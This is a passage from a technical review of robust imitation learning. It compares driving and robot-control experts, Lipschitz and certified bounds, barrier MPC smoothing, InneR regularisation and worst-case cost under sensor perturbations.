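According to *CaRL* (2025), PDM-Lite receives the type of difficult scenario that is about to occur, which no existing perception system can predict, and uses special rules for some types. It also slows down for pedestrians who are still hidden behind a parked vehicle. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed it to brake later and more sharply, when the pedestrian was easier to see. Models trained on the new demonstrations hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, while PDM-Lite's own collision rate stayed the same.

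The action changes more abruptly in the new behaviour than in the old one, but the learner can see the cause. An abrupt expert is therefore not necessarily hard to imitate on clean inputs, though an adversary that can hide the pedestrian may still exploit the threshold.

In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) aligned PDM-Lite with its student more thoroughly. Their version ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view. It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if exact speed measurements would rule out a collision. It also leaves more room for oncoming traffic at some junctions and drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.

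They then trained the same student model on sets of demonstrations of the same size from each expert. The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. The student's scores are averages over three separately trained models.

| Driving score | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
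|---|---|---|
| Student of PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Student of LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| PDM-Lite itself | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD itself | 73 | 96.8 |

On the long routes, the student's score rose by half although the two experts drove equally well. The student and the amount of data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the imitation gap was holding the student back, though it was not the only problem. Nguyen and colleagues later improved the student's design, sensors and training data, and the best version reached 62 on Longest6 v2. They attribute most of the remaining shortfall to the usual weaknesses of cloning, such as compounding errors.

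The comparison also suggests that invariance doesn't necessarily make an expert a good teacher. PDM-Lite ignores the weather, as *DriveLM* notes, while the LEAD expert drives more slowly in heavy rain. The LEAD expert had the better student, probably because a student that sees less in the rain should also drive more cautiously. But Nguyen and colleagues changed several rules at once, so the effect of this one on the scores is unclear. They also did not test the students under attack.

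### How to measure ε_e

For a program that reads the same kind of input as the learner, measuring ε_e takes three steps:

1. Train the learner and an adversary. Run the learner under attack, and let the expert follow along on the clean states without controlling anything. At every step, save s_t, f(s_t) and the expert's memory.
2. Query the expert on s_t and on f(s_t), restoring the saved memory before each query, and calculate the distance D between its two actions. For a stochastic policy, compare the two distributions of actions.
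3. Average D over all steps and runs.

If the expert has memory, the engineer should also run a second copy that receives only the perturbed states and compare its actions with the first copy's. For the CausalWorld script, this comparison would include the lasting effect of a false reading in phase 0, which step 2 would count only once.

A report of the average change in action should also give the largest change found and the share of steps on which the action jumped. An average of 0.01 could mean that the steering always changes by 0.01 or that the program brakes fully for no reason on 1% of steps, and these may have very different consequences.

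Detecting rare jumps in the expert's action takes many runs. Steps within a run are not independent, so the reliability of the estimate depends on the number of runs. If no jump occurs in 300 independent runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that jumps occur in at most about 1% of runs under that attack, though another adversary might cause them more often. For a script, the engineer can find the thresholds in the code and test states on either side of each one. For a neural network, the engineer can train a second adversary to change the expert's action as much as possible, but the largest change it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case.

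The procedure does not work directly for a privileged expert, because the expert cannot take a perturbed image as input. Its ε_e is zero by construction, so the imitation gap is measured instead. An engineer can estimate this gap as Weihs and colleagues do, by training an auxiliary policy on the learner's inputs and measuring how far its predictions remain from the expert's actions. Training the auxiliary policy on perturbed inputs includes the effect of the attack in the estimate. The estimate may be too high, because imperfect training can also contribute to the error.

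## Guarantees that do not need an invariant expert

If the expert turns out to be sensitive, an engineer can still limit how strongly the *learner* reacts to its input. When the learner's policy has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε changes its action by at most L·ε. The triangle inequality then gives

D(π(f(s)), π_e(s)) ≤ D(π(s), π_e(s)) + L·ε.

This is the earlier inequality with L·ε in place of the self-change loss, so it holds for any expert.

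### A flat learner copies a sensitive expert badly

The expert's sensitivity comes back through the imitation error, D(π(s), π_e(s)). Take two clean states s and s′ that are a distance d apart. The learner's actions in them differ by at most L·d, so

D(π(s), π_e(s)) + D(π(s′), π_e(s′)) ≥ D(π_e(s), π_e(s′)) − L·d.

If the expert's action changes between two states faster than L allows, the learner must be wrong in at least one of them, even if nobody tampers with its input.

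The program that brakes below 20 m is the extreme case, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a learner copies it by braking with a probability that is one half at 20 m and falls linearly from one to zero, by L per metre. With L = 0.1, the learner always brakes below 15 m and never above 25 m. If distances are uniform between 0 and 100 m, its average error on clean readings is 1/(400·L), and the inequality above implies that no learner with the same L can do better. The table adds an adversary that can shift the reading by up to 1 m.

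| L per metre | Error on clean readings | Bound on the error under attack | Actual worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 6.05% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50.5% | 2% |
| No limit (the expert's own rule) | 0% | none | 2% |

Label conflicts make a 2% error unavoidable here, and a learner with L = 0.5 already achieves it. Lowering L further only adds mistakes, but an engineer who chose L to minimise the bound would pick 0.05 and get three times the unavoidable error. The bound is misleading because it adds L·ε in every state, although the learner's braking probability changes only in a band around 20 m.

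### Certificates for the loss of reward

A robustness certificate limits the damage to performance instead of the disagreement with the expert. Let V_π(s) be the learner's expected discounted reward from state s, with discount factor γ and a reward between 0 and R_max at each step. For stochastic policies, Wu and colleagues prove that every allowed f satisfies

V_π(s) − V_{π∘f}(s) ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)² · L·ε.

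The argument uses the performance difference lemma. In each state, the adversary can move a probability of at most L·ε from good actions to bad ones. The future reward after any action lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so this shift lowers the expected future reward by at most L·ε·R_max/(1 − γ). Summing the discounted losses over all future steps multiplies this bound by another 1/(1 − γ). The published proof drops a factor of 2 when it converts a sum of probability differences into a total variation distance, but the final constant is correct for nonnegative rewards.

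The theorem extends a result by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a formal model of a task under sensory perturbation. Their bound multiplies the largest change in the policy's action distribution by

2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this is 19,802, about twice the 10,000 in the newer certificate. The older bound also holds for negative rewards.

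Even the smaller constant is very large. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the learner's total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so a bound of 10,000·L·ε is informative only if L·ε is below 0.01. For a driver whose braking probability changes by 0.1 per metre, the adversary must be limited to shifting the reading by less than 10 cm.

Like the bound for ARIL, this bound becomes much tighter if we replace the whole future reward with u, the largest loss in total reward that one wrong action can cause. The bound is then u·L·ε/(1 − γ), which for u = 1 is informative whenever L·ε is below 1.

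For deterministic policies, Wu and colleagues replace R_max/(1 − γ)² with

(1/(1 − γ)) · (L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)),

where L_r limits how fast the reward changes with the action, and L_P does the same for the distribution of the next state. They measure changes in that distribution by total variation. This is a problem if the dynamics are deterministic, because two slightly different actions then usually lead to two different next states with certainty. The total variation distance is 1 however close the actions are, so L_P is infinite. Three of the four tasks in the paper's experiments combine a deterministic policy with a simulated body that moves deterministically, and the certificate gives no finite bound for them.

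The fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, uses a stochastic policy with two actions. Wu and colleagues set the network's Lipschitz constant to 10 and allowed perturbations of ε = 0.1. Their general formula gives L = 20 for the policy, so the bound on total variation distance is L·ε = 2, even though that distance cannot exceed 1. A direct calculation for two actions gives L = 5 and L·ε = 0.5, which is still 50 times too large for a useful certificate at γ = 0.99.

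### Lipschitz learners under attack

Limiting the Lipschitz constant may help in practice even if the certificate guarantees nothing. Wu and colleagues rescale each layer's weights during training and penalise the product of the layers' norms when it exceeds a target. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, usually a loose one, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change as much as they can.

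They cloned experts trained by reinforcement learning, using 100 recorded runs per task. They then attacked the clones with random noise and two stronger methods. One trains an adversary to change the clone's action as much as possible. The other, Robust Sarsa, looks for perturbations that lead to actions with a low estimated future reward. The table gives average rewards, with standard deviations for the most harmful of the three attacks.

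| Task | ε | No attack: plain → Lipschitz | Worst attack: plain cloning | Worst attack: Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.03 | 3,340 → 3,330 | 889 ± 496 | 1,094 ± 510 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 0.03 | 4,378 → 4,370 | 1,394 ± 1,551 | 2,268 ± 1,689 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 → 5,313 | 2,348 ± 1,317 | 3,548 ± 1,023 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 → 473 | 186 ± 7 | 207 ± 14 |

The averages improved on every task with little loss of clean performance, but the attacked learners still lost between a third and two thirds of their reward. The large spreads make the gain on Hopper uncertain, while the gain on CartPole is small but clearer. Each average covers 75 episodes against each of four trained adversaries, so the 300 episodes are not 300 independent tests.

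The CartPole results also depend on the choice of attack. Against the adversary that maximises the change in action, the Lipschitz learner earned 301 and the plain one 195. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the Lipschitz learner's advantage fell from 106 to 21. A learner that resists changes in its actions may still be vulnerable to the few changes that lower its reward.

The certificate compares the attacked learner with the same learner on clean inputs. To compare the attacked learner with the expert, Wu and colleagues add the reward lost through poor imitation.

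### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) bounds two losses separately. It bounds the learner's extra cost over the expert on clean measurements in terms of the learner's largest imitation error. It bounds the further cost added by measurement errors in terms of the learner's Lipschitz constant and the size of those errors.

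The main example is a vehicle that follows a reference path. The expert is a linear controller that reads the vehicle's position and velocity, and its Lipschitz constant L is 0.51. A learner limited to L = 1 can copy this expert exactly, so it tracks the path equally well. But when the measurements are wrong by up to 0.5, both track it noticeably worse. A second learner, limited to L = 0.1, tracks the path poorly even with accurate measurements, and the same errors hardly change its performance.

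Measurement errors can change the first learner's action by up to 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255 and the second's by up to 0.05. Raising the limit on L from 0.1 to 0.51 lowers the first loss and raises the second. Raising it further changes neither loss, because the learner already copies the expert exactly.

A user's total loss is the sum of the two losses, so the second learner isn't necessarily the better choice just because its performance stays steady under measurement errors. It may consistently perform worse than a more sensitive learner does under attack.

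A flatter policy can even make false readings more harmful. On the cambered road, the car's distance from the centre doubles at every step unless the driver steers. Suppose the learner steers at −L·x and the adversary adds d to every reading. The next position is then

x_{t+1} = (2 − L)·x_t − L·d,

and for L between 1 and 2 the car settles L·d/(L − 1) from the centre. This is 3d for the expert's slope of 1.5, but 6d for a flatter learner with a slope of 1.2. At 1 or below, the learner can't bring the car back at all. The worst-case distance is smallest at L = 2, where it is 2d, so the learner least affected by false readings is *steeper* than the expert.

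This is consistent with the theorem of Al Makdah and colleagues, which requires the learner to stay close enough to the expert to keep the system stable. L measures only the immediate change in the action. On an unstable system, a flat policy also corrects past errors more slowly, which can outweigh the benefit of reacting less to the false reading.

### Smoothing the expert before copying it

An engineer can change the expert instead of forcing the learner to be smoother than the expert. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* for experts that plan with linear dynamics, linear limits and quadratic costs. One of their examples has only two state coordinates and plans of ten steps, yet the original expert's rule has 261 linear pieces. A learner that misses a jump in slope between two pieces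 can become unstable there.

Their method, barrier MPC, replaces the hard limits with a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound as the plan approaches a limit. A weight η sets the strength of the penalty. For the planner on the cambered road, with steering limited to between −1 and 1, the smoothed expert minimises

(2x + a)² + a²/3 − η · log(1 − a²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = −(2/3)·a − (η/2)·a/(1 − a²).

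At 67 cm from the centre, where the original expert reaches full steering, the smoothed expert steers at 0.82 of the limit with η = 0.1 and at 0.98 with η = 0.001. Making η a hundred times smaller reduces the error about tenfold, in line with the paper's general bound, which is proportional to √η.

If a smooth function stays within e of a function with a kink, its slope must somewhere change at a rate of at least order 1/e. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that barrier MPC achieves this best possible trade-off between accuracy and smoothness along at least one direction. A large η weakens the expert everywhere. Near the centre of the cambered road, the expert's slope is −1/(2/3 + η/2), so with η above 2/3 the expert no longer steers strongly enough to bring the car back.

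The learner's guarantee comes from the same theory as TaSIL. Suppose errors of size e in the expert's actions move its state by at most Γ·e. If a smooth and equally stable learner matches the expert's actions to within a small error e on the expert's runs, and roughly matches the slopes of the expert's policy there, then the learner's state always stays within 8·Γ·e of the expert's.

That guarantee assumes correct readings, and smoothing does little to relax the assumption. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the smoothed expert's slope is a weighted average of the original's slopes, here −1.5 and zero, so the slope changes more gradually but is not necessarily much smaller. A false reading can still change the action by up to L·ε. An engineer has to add this to e and use closed-loop stability to bound its effect.

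Experts with thresholds need another kind of smoothing because their actions jump, not just their slopes. Randomised smoothing replaces the expert's action with its average over randomly shifted inputs. With uniform shifts of up to 5 m, the braking program becomes the stochastic driver described earlier, and L falls from infinity to 0.1 per metre.

Averaging can also destroy the expert's competence. For the expert that passes an obstacle on the left or the right, the average action at the centre is to drive straight into the obstacle. Pfrommer and colleagues note that randomised smoothing does not preserve a controller's stability, and barrier MPC did better than smoothing in their experiments.

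### Ignoring only what is irrelevant

A robot that picks up a cup should respond when the cup moves but not when a banana moves beside it. Action invariance to the banana's position is a reasonable assumption about almost any expert. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* proposes InneR, a method that trains the learner to ignore these irrelevant changes without making it less sensitive to everything else.

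Suppose the state has n coordinates and the action has m, with n larger than m. A small change Δ in the state changes the action by about J(s)·Δ, where J(s) is the matrix of the policy's derivatives. This matrix sends at least n − m independent directions to zero, so small changes in those directions have almost no effect on the action. In an ordinary clone, however, these directions vary erratically from state to state, so the banana may affect the action in one state but not in the next.

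InneR makes these directions more consistent in three steps:

1. For each state in a training batch, find the eight states, including itself, whose ignored directions are most alike.
2. Average the matrix JᵀJ over these eight states and compute its eigenvalues, which measure the policy's average sensitivity in different directions.
3. Penalise the share of the total that comes from the n − m smallest eigenvalues.

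If these smallest eigenvalues are zero, the learner ignores the same n − m directions at all eight states. The penalty is a share of the total, so the learner cannot reduce it just by reacting less to everything. Grouping similar states also lets the relevant directions change during a task. For example, a robot stacking two blocks can ignore the second block until it has picked up the first.

In a simulated task, a point had to reach a goal, and the experimenters added irrelevant coordinates to the state. As the number of coordinates rose from 8 to 32, the plain clone's final distance from the goal grew from 0.5 to 7.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.9 with InneR. Penalties on the overall size of J made the clone worse at every number of coordinates tested.

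The method also helped a physical robot arm close a coffee maker, stack cubes and push a pot. Each figure in the table combines 20 trials of each task, and the distractors were an apple, an orange and a banana.

| Average success | No distractors | Three distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning (diffusion policy) | 73.3% | 18.3% |
| With InneR | 75.0% | 56.7% |

This is strong evidence that InneR helps with distractors, but the learner did not become invariant to them. It reacted only 15% to 19% less than the plain clone when a distractor moved, while its reaction to the relevant objects stayed within 13% of the clone's. Such a modest change may not explain the whole improvement.

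InneR offers less protection when the relevant readings are wrong. With random noise of 1 mm on all object positions and three distractors, the robot closed the coffee maker in 50% of trials, compared with 20% for plain cloning. With 2 mm of noise, it failed. Each method had only ten trials at each noise level, and none of the noise was adversarial.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who reduced sensitivity in general and improved robustness with little loss of clean performance. Part of the difference is probably due to how strongly each method restricted sensitivity. On the physical robot, the general penalty reduced a measure of overall sensitivity more than a hundredfold, whereas Wu and colleagues chose limits that left clean performance almost unchanged. The tests also differed, because distractors can move a long way while the attacks on the walking bodies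 changed the state only slightly.

A learner can satisfy InneR by consistently ignoring the wrong direction in its input. In the earlier car example, a camera reads x and a satellite reads y, and the two always agree in the recordings. The expert steers at −0.5x, and the learner at −0.25x − 0.25y. In every state, this learner ignores the direction in which x rises and y falls equally, so its InneR penalty is zero even though it still reacts to an attack on y. Partial correlation is less of a problem. In experiments where relevant and irrelevant coordinates were strongly but not perfectly correlated during training, InneR roughly halved the point's final error after the correlation disappeared.

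The theory covers only small changes and does not bound task performance. Training took 5 times as long for a diffusion policy and 6.5 times as long for a simple network. The experiments used object positions and other state readings, not camera images.

### Minimising cost under attack

If an attack makes it impossible to match a sensitive expert, an engineer can aim for a low cost instead. In the earlier braking example, this would favour the 21 m threshold, because the car then never brakes later than the expert would.

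For a fixed, memoryless policy, Zhang and colleagues show how to calculate the exact effect of the strongest adversary. In terms of discounted cost, let W(s) be the greatest expected cost that an adversary can cause from state s. It satisfies

W(s) = max_ŝ Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · [ C(s, a) + γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′) ],

where the maximum is over all perturbed states ŝ within ε of s. Starting from any guess for W, one can apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each round reduces the largest error by at least a factor of γ. The result requires neither an expert nor a Lipschitz constant. It does require the cost function and the dynamics, and the calculation is practical only for a fairly small number of states.

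Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. Zhang and colleagues describe a task with three states in which the best action is 2 in the first state and 1 in the other two. An adversary makes the first state look like the second, and the other two look like the first. A policy optimal on clean inputs then takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing, which is worse than acting at random.

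In ordinary tasks of this kind, some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can fail under attack. There may be no deterministic policy that does as well as one that randomizes its actions. Even if randomized policies are allowed, there may be no policy that is best from every state, because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another.

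These results are about memoryless policies. A learner with memory can sometimes detect a perturbation because successive readings are inconsistent. Suppose the car moves exactly 2 m per step towards an obstacle and the adversary can shift each reading by up to 1 m. The adversary makes two successive readings both equal r. A memoryless learner must treat them alike, but one that remembers the first reading can work out the true distances:

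- From the first reading, the distance was between r − 1 and r + 1.
- From the second, it was between r − 1 and r + 1 one step later, and so between r + 1 and r + 3 at the first step.
- Both are possible only if the distance was r + 1 at first and is now r − 1.

The perturbation has revealed the exact position. More generally, the learner can keep a range of possible distances, subtract 2 m from each at every step, and discard those that the new reading rules out.

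Memory does not help against a perturbation that is consistent over time. If one car starts at 30 m and the adversary always adds 1 m, its readings are 31, 29, 27 and so on. A second car that starts at 32 m produces the same readings if the adversary always subtracts 1 m. The expert brakes when the first car reaches 18 m, but does not brake for the second car, which is then at 20 m. No learner can distinguish the two runs. Label conflicts can therefore still occur with memory, but only between whole histories that look the same.

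Such a filter needs a model of the dynamics and a known limit on ε. If the adversary exceeds that limit or the assumed speed of the car is wrong, the learner may discard the true distance. A trained memory does not need an explicit model, but it provides no certificate. While the adversary is fixed, the policy faces an ordinary task in which it sees only f(s), and past observations can help it infer s. The most resistant Ant policies in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with learned adversaries used a trained memory.

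Training a policy to minimize cost gives up a main advantage of imitation, because someone must write the cost function that demonstrations were meant to replace. The policy also has to train under attack, usually in a simulator. Demonstrations can still provide a starting policy, and their quality then affects how long training takes, but the guarantee no longer depends on how the expert would respond to f(s).

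| Approach | Assumption about the expert | What it bounds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz limit with the triangle inequality | None | Disagreement with the expert's clean action | A flat learner copies a sensitive expert badly |
| Certificate of Wu and colleagues | None | Reward the learner loses under attack, compared with its own clean reward | Uninformative unless L·ε is very small; no finite bound for deterministic policies with deterministic dynamics |
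| Two-part bound of Al Makdah and colleagues | Optimal, Lipschitz and stabilising | Extra cost from imperfect imitation and from measurement errors | Lowering one part can raise the other |
| Barrier MPC | A planner with linear dynamics and limits that is stable after smoothing | Distance between the learner's run and the smoothed expert's, with correct readings | The expert changes, and the learner must match its slopes |
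| InneR | Similar states share the same irrelevant directions | No bound on cost; a zero penalty means that grouped states ignore the same small changes | Training takes 5 to 6.5 times as long, and the learner may ignore the wrong directions |
| Exact worst-case cost of a fixed policy | None | The greatest cost any allowed adversary can cause | Known cost and dynamics, and few enough states to compute |
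| Filter with memory | None | The range of true states consistent with all readings so far | A correct model and a known ε; consistent shifts remain undetected |
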